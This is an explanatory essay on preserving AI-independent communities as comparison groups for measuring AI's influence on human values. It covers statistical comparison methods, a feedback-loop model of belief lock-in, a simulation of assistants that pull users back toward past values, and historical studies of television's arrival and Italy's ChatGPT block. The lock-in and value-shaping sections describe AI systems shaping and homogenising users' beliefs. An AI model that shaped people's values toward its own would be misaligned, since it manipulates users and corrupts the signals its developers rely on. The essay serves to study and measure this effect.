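# Preserving AI-independent human communities as reference populations for values

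## What a reference population for values is, and why one might be wanted

A reference population for values is a group of people whose values someone compares with those of AI users to detect or correct AI's influence. The idea is modeled on the control group in a medical trial, where patients who don't take a drug show what would have happened to the others without it. Here the drug is the large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the outcome is what people think is right, fair or worth having. Candidates range from religious communities that restrict technology to courts and journals that forbid AI in some of their work. No published work appears to explicitly propose the idea. Parts of it can be found in causal statistics, conservation, political philosophy and research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as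 people intend), and a few writers have come close to proposing it for other reasons.

### The circularity

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move back to her home town to look after her father, who can no longer live alone. The answer is kind and sensible, and it dwells on her career, her limits and the paid care available nearby. She stays where she is, and comes to think that grown children owe their parents less than she used to believe. A year later she answers a survey on family duties. She also does paid work rating chatbot replies, and gives high marks to those that sound reasonable to her. Developers use ratings like hers to train the next model and surveys like that one to test it. The next model agrees with the public about family duty more closely than the last one did, but developers can't tell from the agreement score whether the model moved towards people's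 views or those views had already shifted towards the model's.

AI learns from people, influences them, and learns from them again in a feedback loop. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems change what people want, identifies a problem this creates in training. If people form preferences partly by talking with a system, the system helps produce the signals that developers optimise it on. Developers then cannot tell from measuring satisfied preferences whether a system respects its users or has shaped them to want what it offers. Researchers use mathematical models of the loop to study whether it ends in lock-in, a state in which a belief or value has become dominant and is very hard to dislodge.

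Benchmarks have the same problem as training. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* describes SAIA, a method for monitoring commercial models. Researchers would choose values from the World Values Survey, put standardised questions about them to AI systems, compare the replies with human samples from different countries, and repeat this over time. The study behind it found that commercial LLMs, especially GPT-4, expressed more favourable sentiment about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) than three human samples did. Its author adds that societies could gradually drift towards the values of the most widely used systems, but says the study does not show this happening. If it did happen, the human samples would move towards the models, and the benchmark would record increasing alignment.

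There is some evidence for the middle step of the loop, in which AI changes people's values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which conversation with an LLM temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns. The shift may not have time to wear off in people who consult a chatbot every day. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that users who treat AI output as neutral information may import its values without knowing it, so asking them whether AI has changed their minds is a poor way to find out. The same paper notes that AI advice can also show people alternatives they would never have considered.

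### What the terms cover

Values here are what people hold to be good, right or important, and how they rank these things when they conflict. Researchers can't observe values directly, so they infer them from people's answers and choices. A change in values isn't necessarily harmful. The classification guide in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how LLM use can disempower people, separates distorted value judgments from "genuine moral learning", in which a user reflects on an AI's perspective and reaches a view that feels authentically their own, even if it is new. The woman with the ageing father may have learned something true about guilt. A reference population could at best show that AI changed her values, but not whether the change was for the worse.

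A holdout is a person or group that does not use AI, by choice, by rule or by assignment. A holdout becomes a reference population only when somebody compares it with people who do use AI. Insulation is how far a group is out of reach of AI's direct and indirect influence, and leakage is the influence that reaches the group anyway through other people, texts or institutions. For example, a man who has never used a chatbot may talk every Sunday to a sister who uses one. Speech may carry some of this influence. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found that words LLMs overuse were becoming more common in unscripted podcasts, though they leave open whether AI is the cause. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, suggests that AI can also affect people without any AI text reaching them, because once nearly everyone has adopted chatbots,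 the friend a person would have phoned may be busy with one.

Independent drift is change in a group's values that would have happened without AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists the usual sources: slow cultural change, generational turnover, and sudden shifts in conditions. Self-selection is the bias that arises when people who join a group already differ from those who do not. For example, people who refuse AI are unlikely to be a random sample of the public.

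### Measuring, storing and checking

Such a group might do three different jobs, and a group that suits one of them can be useless for another.

One use of a reference population is to measure AI's influence, which requires a comparable group. Its members need not be wise, but researchers must have asked them the same questions before AI arrived, and their values should have been changing at about the same pace and in the same direction as everyone else's. Neighbouring fields still lack an agreed starting point. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) brought together sixteen investigators and researchers to discuss how generative AI is changing the information people receive, one of the four foundational questions they came away with was what baseline to measure change against. The starting level may matter less than how groups compare with it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human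 Scales* (2026), which deals with capabilities rather than values, compares human data to the metre or the degree Celsius, where the choice of unit is fairly arbitrary and the important thing is how different groups map onto the scale. For values, this works only if the reference population's values stay the same or change in a way that somebody can track.

A second use of a reference population is to preserve values that might otherwise disappear. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes "value collapse", in which users drift from the rich mix of things they cared about towards thin goals that are easy to optimise. A community that still practises the richer version keeps it available for others to take up again. Being typical is no advantage for this purpose, since ten small, dissimilar communities probably hold more values than one large average one. Self-selection also does little harm.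 Drift is more serious, because a community whose values change loses what it was meant to preserve, whereas measurement still works if users and the reference group drift together. A community may also preserve bad values along with good ones. For example, a village that maintains the duty to care for ageing parents may also maintain the rule that daughters do all the work. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* observes that very stable institutions could entrench badly chosen values, but also that humane values and liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run.

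The third job is to act as a check on decisions, so that the group's disagreement can, for example, delay a regulator's rule or make a developer justify a model's behaviour. This takes authority, which neither of the other jobs requires. It also takes knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with insulation. People who have never met AI have little basis for judging a decision about it, and briefing them is itself a form of leakage. Size is also a problem. *From Human-Level AI Tales* notes that even a sample of the whole world can be dominated by patterns from big countries such as India and China. A community of a few thousand has the opposite problem, since it is hard to justify making everyone else answer to it.

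### What a comparison can and cannot recover

For the measuring job the difficulties fit into one line of algebra. The standard tool is difference-in-differences, an estimate of an effect that takes the change in the exposed group minus the change in the comparison group. Let T be AI's effect on users' support for some value, in percentage points, and let L be the share of that effect that leaks to the reference group. Let Gu and Gr be the background changes, meaning how far support would have moved among users and in the reference group had there been no AI. Users then change by T + Gu in total, and the reference group by LT + Gr. Subtracting the second from the first gives

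D = (1 − L)T + (Gu − Gr)

where D is the difference-in-differences. This is bookkeeping and not an empirical finding. A researcher observes D and wants T, and the other three quantities are out of sight.

Some invented numbers show how much that matters. A survey asks, before and after chatbots arrive, whether grown children have a duty to care for their parents. Agreement falls from 60% to 48% among AI users and from 55% to 52% in the reference group. The changes are −12 and −3 points, so D is −9. Assume for the moment that the background change is the same in both groups. The answer still depends on leakage:

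| Share of AI's effect that leaks (L) | AI's effect on users (T) | Background change in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9 points | −3 points |
| One quarter | −12 points | 0 |
| One half | −18 points | +6 points |

Every row reproduces the survey exactly. With no leakage, AI sped up a decline that was already under way. With a quarter leaking, AI caused the whole decline, including the 3 points lost in the group that was supposed to be free of it. With half leaking, support would have risen by 6 points without AI, and AI turned the rise into a fall. Choosing between the rows requires separate evidence about leakage, such as how often members of the reference group talk with users or read what AI has written. Asking more people the same survey questions would not help to choose between them.

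As L approaches one, the AI term vanishes from D, however large T is. The two groups would therefore change in step if AI had no effect, but also if it affected everybody equally. D can also exaggerate the effect on users. A community that defines itself against AI might harden its views in reaction, which would make L negative.

Unequal background change is at least as serious. Perhaps nothing leaked, but the users were younger and more urban, and their support was going to fall by 12 points anyway while the reference group's fell by 3. Then T is zero and the data are again the same. Self-selection biases the result in this case because the subtraction removes the initial gap between 60% and 55%, but not the difference in how the two groups' support was already changing.

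*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* raises the possibility that widely used assistants, fitted to people's existing preferences, could anchor them to old values and slow the evolution of norms. If support for some value would have fallen by 6 points everywhere without AI, but AI held its users in place, a survey would show no change among users and a 6-point drop in a perfectly insulated reference group. A casual reader might conclude that the reference group had drifted, even though the difference came from AI's effect on its users.

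Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces. In one experiment he describes, fifteen minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as fifteen minutes with an anonymous stranger online, whereas watching YouTube or sitting with one's thoughts did not reduce it. Communities that do without chatbots tend to have something else instead, such as a congregation, close neighbours or elders whose opinion counts, so comparing them with AI users means comparing AI use with an entire way of life.

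Randomised trials avoid some of this by assigning people to groups at random, but they have difficulties too. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, all of whom had run, or were running, studies of how access to AI changes people's performance. All but one of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants. The experts reported difficulties with control groups that could easily get access to AI, models that changed mid-study, and shifting baselines. Values are harder to score than task performance, and researchers do not randomly assign people to a religious community for twenty years.

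### Near-proposals

The closest published example of using a community as a reference population may be MercatorNet's *Most countercultural of all*, an opinion piece which says that the Amish have "unwittingly become a control group" for, among other things, social ills associated with large technology companies. It is about modern life in general and does not discuss AI's effect on values. The Conversation's *It's time for us to talk about creating AI-free spaces* argues for a right to "AI-free sanctuaries" to protect the people inside them, but does not consider comparing those people with anyone else.

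*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* goes much further ("fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself). It proposes that anyone alive today should be able to move to a galaxy that nothing outside can influence and where AGI is permanently banned, except for whatever enforces the ban. The main reason given is that keeping such a concrete, long-lasting demand in view helps people judge whether letting an AI improve itself would go well. Another is respect for each existing person. The proposal comes close to the idea of a reference population in one respect. It says AI should influence people's thinking as little as possible before they choose, and that ideally the version of each person from before AGI would make the choice, which amounts to giving authority to earlier, uninfluenced values.

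In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants people to have time and safety to work out what they care about while AI systems compete for money and power on their behalf. He imagines this taking ten years or more, perhaps a generation. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on these questions, replied that shelter might not preserve good thinking. He argued that people hold beliefs partly as signals, much as they wear clothes, so norms of reasoning can drift at random as fashions do, and competition may have kept that drift in bounds. Christiano accepted that competition serves as a sanity check, but saw little empirical support for widespread, permanent backsliding. Neither had direct evidence about the long run. A weaker form of the worry also applies to reference populations and is hard to dismiss, because a protected group keeps changing and the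 protection may affect how it changes.

### Four questions for every case

1. Is the group insulated? What matters is indirect contact as well as use, and whether anyone has measured it.
2. Whom does it represent? A group may stand in for the wider public, for its own members only, or for a way of life that few others would choose.
3. How does it change on its own? Without a record from before AI, nobody can separate drift from leakage.
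4. By what right does it check others? Insulation and careful measurement give a group no claim to overrule anyone, and its members may not want the part.

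## A mathematical model of the feedback loop, with some people left out

If AI and its users keep learning from each other, people who stay out of the exchange might show how far the users have moved, and enough of them might prevent runaway feedback. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model that can be extended to work out both effects. The paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, also reports simulations and an analysis of real chat logs.

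### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, a group of people want to know a single number, such as how many hours of help a frail parent typically needs in a week. At every step, each person makes a new observation that is noisy but right on average. A person's private belief is the average of her own observations so far. Her confidence in that belief is measured by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. After t observations, the precision is t/σ², where σ² is the variance of a single observation.

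Each person also has an aggregate belief, which combines their private belief with what others report. Others see only this aggregate belief. It is a weighted average in which more confident beliefs count for more, which is correct under Bayes' theorem as long as the beliefs rest on separate evidence.

A trust matrix W records who listens to whom. Its entry for persons i and j is the number by which i multiplies j's claimed confidence before using it. At 0, i ignores j. At 0.5, i takes j's evidence to be worth half what j claims, and at 1, i accepts the claim in full. If p stands for everybody's private confidence and q for their aggregate confidence, the update is

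q(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + W q(t)

The human–AI version has N members: one LLM and N − 1 people who talk to the LLM but not to each other. The LLM gives each person's belief the weight λ1, which represents how strongly it learns from human preferences. Each person gives the LLM's belief the weight λ2. (The equations give the LLM observations of its own too.)

A woman who consults the LLM treats its answer as an independent opinion, but the answer already includes what she told it earlier, so she counts her own evidence twice. She becomes more confident, the LLM learns from her more confident belief, and its next answer supports that belief more strongly. Each round trip from people to the LLM and back multiplies the existing confidence by (N − 1)λ1λ2.

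If that product is below 1, the feedback fades and everyone's beliefs approach the truth. Above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady pace, so new observations soon count for almost nothing and beliefs stop changing. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of settling on the true value. In their numerical runs, fifteen at each setting, beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9, did so with too much confidence at 1.0, and settled on a false value every time at 1.1. The theorem as printed refers to private beliefs, but the proof concerns aggregate ones. Only aggregate beliefs can settle on a false value, because the average of a person's own unbiased observations always approaches the truth.

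With 100 people, both weights need only be above 0.1 for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues caution that lock-in isn't automatic in very large groups, because people may give each voice less weight as the group grows. Their model also leaves out forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and what LLMs learn from sources other than people.

### Adding holdouts

In the human–AI version, everyone trusts the LLM at least a little. The equations also work with zero trust, so the model could include holdouts. The paper doesn't include any, and the results that follow are derived from its model.

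Suppose m people trust the LLM and the rest ignore it. The LLM may still learn from a holdout, but nothing it sends back changes her belief, so no round trip passes through her. In the appendix to the paper the growth factor is a sum over people, in which each person contributes the LLM's trust in her times her trust in the LLM. A holdout contributes zero. The threshold therefore becomes mλ1λ2 = 1. With 100 people and both weights at 0.12:

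| Holdouts | AI users (m) | mλ1λ2 | Users' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.44 | Lock in |
| 10 | 90 | 1.30 | Lock in |
| 30 | 70 | 1.01 | Lock in |
| 31 | 69 | 0.99 | Approach the truth |
| 40 | 60 | 0.86 | Approach the truth |

Ten holdouts can't keep the other ninety from locking in a false belief, but they still reach the truth themselves because they rely only on their own observations. In principle, comparing the two groups' beliefs would then reveal the lock-in.

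It could take a long time, though. The theorem proves that the frozen value is wrong but doesn't give the size of the error. For ninety users, the same equations give a typical error about one thirtieth of the error in a single observation. The error is this small because the users have frozen on something close to an average of everyone's early observations, and ninety people's mistakes largely cancel. A lone holdout needs more than 800 observations to be as accurate, and ten holdouts who pool theirs need about 85 each. Until then, the locked-in users are probably closer to the truth than the holdouts meant to check them.

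The three factors multiply, so 31 people becoming holdouts weakens the loop only as much as all 100 trusting the LLM 31% less. In the example, the LLM gives people a total weight of 100 × 0.12 = 12. If 40 people leave and the developer spreads the same total over the remaining 60, each person's weight rises to 0.2, and the product returns to 60 × 0.2 × 0.12 = 1.44. Leaving therefore helps only if the LLM learns less from people overall or keeps learning from the holdouts as before.

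Holdouts also still listen to other people, who may not be a better source. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models how errors spread when people get some information from each other and some from an AI that retrains on what people believe. Without regulation, the paper's two basic equations imply that errors die out only if (1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) + μ] is below 1. Here δ is the share of error that people remove by checking, α is how much human conversation magnifies errors, and μ is the share of information that comes from AI. If δ is 0.1 and α is 1.2, the expression equals 1.08 for a society without AI, so errors grow, and 0.99 for a society that gets half its information from AI, so they die out. These numbers are invented, but they show that replacing AI with human conversation can make errors worse in this model.

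### When holdouts listen to users

Now suppose leakage reaches one of the ten holdouts. She never uses the LLM, but she has a friend who does, and she gives that friend a fixed weight of 0.01, which discounts the friend's confidence by 99%.

| Step | Confidence the friend claims, in observations | Share of the holdout's belief, one step later, that rests on her own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 329 | 86% |
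| 50 | About 21,000 | 19% |
| 100 | About 14 million | Under 0.1% |

By step 100 both women have made about 100 observations, but the holdout's belief now comes almost entirely from her friend. A smaller weight would delay this, but any fixed weight above zero has the same result, because exponential growth eventually overtakes steady growth. Below the threshold, leakage does no lasting harm because the users also reach the truth. Leakage spoils the comparison only when the users are wrong, which is when the comparison is needed.

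Leakage can also restart the loop. In the case with 40 holdouts, the product was 0.86, low enough to avoid lock-in. But if the LLM also learns from the holdouts, and each holdout gives one AI-using friend a weight above roughly 0.24, enough influence passes from the LLM through the friend and the holdout back to the LLM to cause lock-in.

This model can be faulted for letting users' confidence grow without limit, since nobody sounds as confident as someone with 14 million observations. If their confidence had a ceiling, a holdout's own evidence would eventually overtake it. But leakage can also prevail without runaway confidence. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly average their neighbours' beliefs with the output of an AI trained on the population's beliefs. Confidence plays no part in this model, yet everyone ends up with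 the same belief, provided that the network connects everybody and at least one person relies on the AI. A holdout who listens to people who listen to users therefore ends up with the same belief as the users.

The reason is that people in this model receive one piece of evidence at the start and nothing afterwards. How much leaks to holdouts therefore depends on how sure the users sound and on whether holdouts keep having experiences of their own to weigh against what they hear. The main result of Acemoglu and colleagues points to a different remedy, slower retraining. When the AI retrains too quickly on beliefs it has shaped, almost no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across different societies, but such weightings exist when it retrains slowly enough. Slower retraining might therefore provide some of the benefit of holdouts without anyone having to give anything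 up.

### Simulated people and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small LLM, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on four topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same LLM played an authority that the simulated people consulted and believed to have expertise, though it drew its views from theirs. Over 200 rounds, opinions on each of the four topics converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

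The instructions probably explain some of this. The authority had to pick whichever existing opinion best matched its own, and the simulated people had to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. Rules like these favour a single, extreme opinion. The simulation also had no holdouts and no new evidence from outside, and Qiu and colleagues name the lack of new evidence as something to fix.

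Their evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. A set of messages scores 1 for diversity if its concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most connected with morality, politics or religion.

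Over the year, these value-laden concepts became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 and more diverse in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. The increase for GPT-3.5-turbo was significant in three of the six combinations of measure and data, so it wasn't limited to one measure. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it may have happened because people were learning to use a versatile tool for more things. In a separate exploratory analysis, heavy users' concepts became less diverse the more they used the chatbot, while light users' concepts became more diverse, but people who found it unhelpful may have stopped using it.

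The second test examines the feedback loop more directly. If new versions carry people's recent views back to them, diversity should start falling faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with data. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo version, however, four of the six measures showed no significant effect, and one of those four estimates was positive. Among the most active 1% of users, with many other factors held constant, all six estimates were negative but only two were significant.

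This is weak evidence for lock-in of values, and Qiu and colleagues call it preliminary. The measure records what people write about rather than what they think of it, so two people who ask about abortion from opposite sides look alike. A new version of the chatbot may also be good at different tasks, which would change what people ask for without any feedback loop. Everyone in WildChat used a chatbot. Writing from the same period by people who didn't would at least show whether their concerns narrowed on the same dates.

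### Assistants that hold on to the past

The Google DeepMind paper *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. It represents each person's values as a position in a space of 60 dimensions, 40 of them shared by everyone and 20 specific to local groups. The position that would serve a person best under current conditions drifts and occasionally jumps. At every step, people move slightly towards that best position, towards their neighbours, and towards their assistant's picture of them, and also shift slightly at random. The assistant's picture is a running average of the person's past values, so it pulls them back towards values they used to hold. The paper calls the strength of this pull "alignment strength".

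After a sudden jump in conditions, people took longer to recover when the assistants' pull was stronger. When the jump was extreme, people whose assistants had a pull strength of 0.1 recovered quickly. At 0.5, they remained far from the new best position and kept using their assistants heavily, because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. The paper calls this a trust trap. Assistants that updated their picture faster did less damage.

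This simulation has no holdouts either, but the formula for steady drift also covers a person whom AI doesn't pull. With the paper's default settings, a person without AI stays 20 steps behind changing conditions, because learning takes time. An AI user stays 40 steps behind, or 120 at a strength of 0.5. Once these lags have settled, users and holdouts move at the same speed. A difference-in-differences study that began then would find no effect, even though AI was keeping its users permanently further behind than the holdouts.

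If all of a holdout's neighbours use assistants, then by the same equations she is 30 steps behind, halfway between an insulated holdout and a user. Only half of AI's effect reaches her through them, because she still learns from her own circumstances. In an extension of the model, AI also affects holdouts without personal contact. If institutions follow the population's average values, AI slows the institutions down too, and holdouts have to live under them.

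The paper also examines what happens when 10% of people have assistants with badly outdated pictures of them. In a random network, the whole population tracks change about 10% less well, but in a network with a few very influential members, the loss can be much greater. By the same reasoning, holdouts would help everyone else in proportion to their influence, so a secluded community might do almost nothing to slow lock-in even if it made an excellent comparison group.

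All of this treats keeping up with changing conditions as good. The paper acknowledges that some changes, such as the erosion of human rights protections, are harmful, and that attachment to past values might then protect people, which could leave the holdouts worse off than the users.

### From facts to values

The lock-in model is about questions that have a true answer, such as how many hours of help a frail father needs, rather than questions that may not have one, such as whether his daughter owes him that help. The same is true of the models by Acemoglu and colleagues, who measure beliefs against an average of everyone's initial evidence, and by Bos and Bosi, who measure them against the truth.

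Part of the lock-in result holds even if there is no true answer. The equation for confidence doesn't contain the unknown number, so the threshold doesn't change. Suppose the observations are experiences of caring or being cared for, and different people learn different things from them. Above the threshold, users would still lock in, becoming so sure of their shared view that no later experience could change it, whether or not it was mistaken.

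Holdouts would no longer reliably reach the truth, because each would settle on whatever her own life had taught her. They could end up far apart, and their average would then have no special standing as a correct answer. A researcher could usefully compare whether the two groups still respond to new experience and how much disagreement remains in each. If a recession changed what holdouts thought about family duty but not what users thought, that would be a sign of lock-in, even if nobody knew which group was right. It could also mean that the recession had hit the holdouts harder.

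The basic model assumes constant trust, but Qiu and colleagues extend the result to trust that differs between people and changes over time, provided that it changes slowly and the growth factor stays above some number greater than 1. The extension doesn't cover people who become suspicious and withdraw their trust, and their withdrawal could bring the group back under the threshold. People may also trust a chatbot on medicine and ignore it on morals, so the same population could be above the threshold for one question and below it for another. The paper doesn't estimate λ1 or λ2 for any real group of users, so it doesn't show whether any such group is above the threshold.

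## Towns without television and a country without ChatGPT

Television reached some places decades after others, often because a hill blocked the signal or nobody had built a transmitter. Researchers who reached a few of these places before television did could compare people who had no television with people who did, and then observe the first group after it got television. These studies are the closest real precedents for a reference population. The nearest equivalent for AI lasted only four weeks, in spring 2023, when Italy lost access to ChatGPT. Economists used the interruption to estimate what difference the chatbot had been making.

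### Notel, Unitel and Multitel

In 1973 one small Canadian town had no television because it lay in a valley that the signal didn't reach. *The Town Without Television, Part 1*, McMillen's comic about the research there, describes it as the last major town in North America without reception. Shortly before broadcasts began, a team led by the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams went to study the residents. They called the town Notel and compared it with two others they called Unitel, which received one Canadian channel, and Multitel, which received American networks as well. The team took measurements in all three towns before television reached Notel and again two years later, and Williams edited the results as *The impact of television* (1986).

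Notel was the reference population until the broadcasts began, when it became the exposed group. The researchers could then compare its changes with those in Unitel and Multitel, as in a difference-in-differences estimate. Notel's lack of television was most informative when it ended, because the researchers could learn more from this comparison than from the initial gap between the towns.

After television came to Notel, observers recorded more physical and verbal aggression among children at play. Williams and her colleagues also concluded that television slowed young children's progress in reading and drew people away from community activities. The result closest to values was that Notel's children came to hold more traditional ideas about what suits boys and what suits girls.

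Because the team studied television's arrival in only one town, a new head teacher or a closed sawmill in the same two years could have produced some of the change, however many children they tested. Other scholars have still relied heavily on the study. The economist Benjamin Olken points out that when Robert Putnam argued in 2000 that television had weakened American community life, the Notel research was his only causal evidence. Olken looked for the same effect in Indonesia, where some villages receive more channels than others. Each extra channel was associated with about 7% fewer social groups in a village. That makes the finding on community life more believable than the others from Notel, because it no longer depends on one town.

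### Fiji and St Helena

In 1995 television came to Nadroga, a province of Fiji, and to St Helena, a British island in the South Atlantic. Researchers were ready to study its effects in both places, and they formed nearly opposite impressions.

Anne Becker led the Fijian research, which studied eating. Fijians had traditionally admired large bodies and hearty appetites, and by the mid-1990s doctors had reported only one case of anorexia in the country. Becker's team gave a standard questionnaire on eating attitudes to 63 ethnic Fijian schoolgirls within a month of television's arrival, and to 65 girls of similar age at the same two schools in 1998. The share with a worryingly high score rose from 12.7% to 29.2%. The share who said they made themselves vomit to control their weight rose from zero to 11.3%. Binge eating didn't increase.

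These changes are large, but they rest on a small number of girls (8 had high scores in 1995 and 19 in 1998). Almost all the girls in the first survey had already watched some television, and 41% had a set at home, so it wasn't strictly a "before" measurement. Becker also describes the three years as a time of rapid social and economic change, in which Fijians were moving from subsistence farming to paid work. The study had no comparison province where the economy changed but television didn't arrive, so nobody can say how much of the rise would have happened without television.

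The evidence about what the girls valued has another gap. In 1998, 74% said they felt too big or fat at least some of the time, and 69% had dieted. The team had not asked about dieting in 1995 because earlier fieldwork had found it to be rare. The most striking shift in values therefore rests on comparing a survey with an anthropologist's description of how things used to be. That description may well be accurate, but it has no percentages or margin of error. A future study of AI could easily repeat this mistake, since the values that AI overturns may be ones that seemed too secure to ask about.

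In 1998 Becker's team asked 30 of the girls about television's influence, and 77% said it had affected how they saw their bodies. They could name the programmes and actresses that had influenced them. This testimony is useful, but the team picked the 30 girls to cover a range of eating and viewing habits, so the percentage doesn't describe all the girls in the schools. Researchers probably couldn't rely on such testimony as much with chatbots, because someone who absorbs an attitude from a helpful answer may not remember picking it up there.

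A later Fijian study gives a rare measurement of leakage. According to Koval, it compared girls aged 15 to 20 across areas with different access to television. About 8% of respondents in a rural area owned a television, compared with 85.5% in an urban one. Their friends' access to television was more strongly associated with symptoms of eating disorders than their own viewing was. A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers would therefore have understated television's effect, perhaps badly.

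*Children's Playground Behaviour Across Five Years of Broadcast Television* (Charlton, Panting and colleagues, 2000) compares video recordings of children aged 3 to 8 in two playgrounds on St Helena before television arrived with recordings of similar children in the same playgrounds five years later. Of its 64 comparisons of pro-social and anti-social behaviour, nine showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about three at the usual 5% threshold, so behaviour may have changed, but not much. *Monitoring Children's Behaviour in a Remote Community Before and Six Years After* compares teachers' ratings of nursery children from 1993 and 2000. It also finds few significant differences, and no increase in the kinds of anti-social behaviour that people often blame on television.

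The St Helena findings are hard to weigh against Notel's because the St Helena team had no comparison island, so an improvement that was coming anyway could have hidden a harmful effect of television. The islanders had also been watching videos for years before broadcasts began. Tony Charlton, who led the project, offered a different explanation, telling Times Higher Education that a healthy family, school and community matter more to children's behaviour than violence on screen. An earlier report in the same publication had described the island's children as among the best behaved in the world.

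If Charlton is right, the result holds for places like St Helena but may not hold where families and schools are under more strain. Remote communities in general present this difficulty, because the closeness that comes with isolation may also protect people from whatever arrives. Something that proves harmless on an island could still do harm in a city. The measurements were also limited to behaviour, such as pushing other children over, and a child's ideas can change a good deal without changing that behaviour.

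### Cable television in Indian villages

Jensen and Oster's *The Power of TV* (2007) measured attitudes more directly than the St Helena team did, and across many villages. It compared changes in rural Indian villages that gained cable television with changes in villages that didn't. On the main measures listed in NBER's summary, *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), women gained autonomy where cable arrived, found wife-beating acceptable in fewer situations, and became less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Girls' school enrolment also rose, and fertility declined, mainly because women waited longer between births. Jensen and Oster estimated that some of these effects were as large as those of about five years of education.

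Notel went without television because it happened to lie in a valley, but private operators supplied cable to these villages. They had reason to prefer villages that were growing richer, where attitudes might already have been changing. Jensen and Oster argue that differences in earlier trends don't explain their results. Another problem is that a woman who has watched a lot of urban television may have learned that educated strangers disapprove of wife-beating, and may tell an interviewer that she disapproves too, without having changed her mind. But fertility also fell, which makes it harder to believe that only the answers changed.

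Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis with the original data and code and got mostly the same results, but some weakened on closer inspection. Cable had no effect on uneducated women, which the village average had concealed. When they built the index of tolerance for violence on more theoretical grounds, the effect shrank, and the effect on autonomy also weakened. They also found errors in how Jensen and Oster had constructed the enrolment figures, and worried that the study had too little statistical power. The study is still fairly good evidence that television changed some attitudes among women with some schooling.

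In Notel, television seems to have made children's ideas about gender more traditional, and in India it seems to have made women's less so. These findings needn't conflict. American and Canadian programmes of the early 1970s may have been more conventional about men and women than life in a small Canadian town, while Indian cable showed women more freedom than village life allowed. In both places people moved towards what they saw on screen. So nobody can infer from these studies whether AI makes people more or less traditional without also knowing what the AI system tends to favour and what its users believed beforehand.

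### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, on privacy grounds. OpenAI cut off users in the country and restored access on 28 April. The block applied to everyone in Italy, whether they liked AI or not, so the people who lost access had not selected themselves. Neighbouring countries such as France kept ChatGPT and could serve as the comparison.

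The block reversed the Notel design. Notel's residents got television for the first time, whereas Italians lost ChatGPT after using it for up to four months.

Most of the research uses GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records what each of them does and when. Three analyses of the same block disagree in instructive ways:

| Study | Days or weeks compared | Comparison countries | Output during the block | Who was most affected |
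|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Two working days before, two after | Austria, France | Chance of releasing software down about 50% | Holders of older accounts |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, revised | Four working days before, four after | Austria, France, Spain | No significant change overall | Newer users, who did more |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | France, Portugal | Down 6.4% | Newest users, who did 15.2% less |

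*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version, covered about 8,000 professional users. Output halved only for releases of finished software, which are rare, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Those users' other output did not fall significantly. Activity was back to normal by the third day.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data on more than 36,000 users and replaced that finding with a different one. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers became slightly more likely to produce something on a given day, by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that they were slow to recognise. More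 experienced programmers worked much as before, although they closed fewer problem reports from users.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, analysed 88,022 users and found that the block hurt novices most. They suggest that Kreitmeir and Raschky missed the damage by looking at too few days. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own analysis found that output fell by 8.7% in the first week of the block, more than over the full four weeks. One team also measured whether a person did anything on a given day, while the other measured how much they did. "Novice" meant the newer half of accounts in one study and the newest quarter in the other. Choices like these can evidently change the sign of a result even when the event is sharp, the samples are huge and computers record the outcome automatically, and surveys of values are probably no less sensitive to them.

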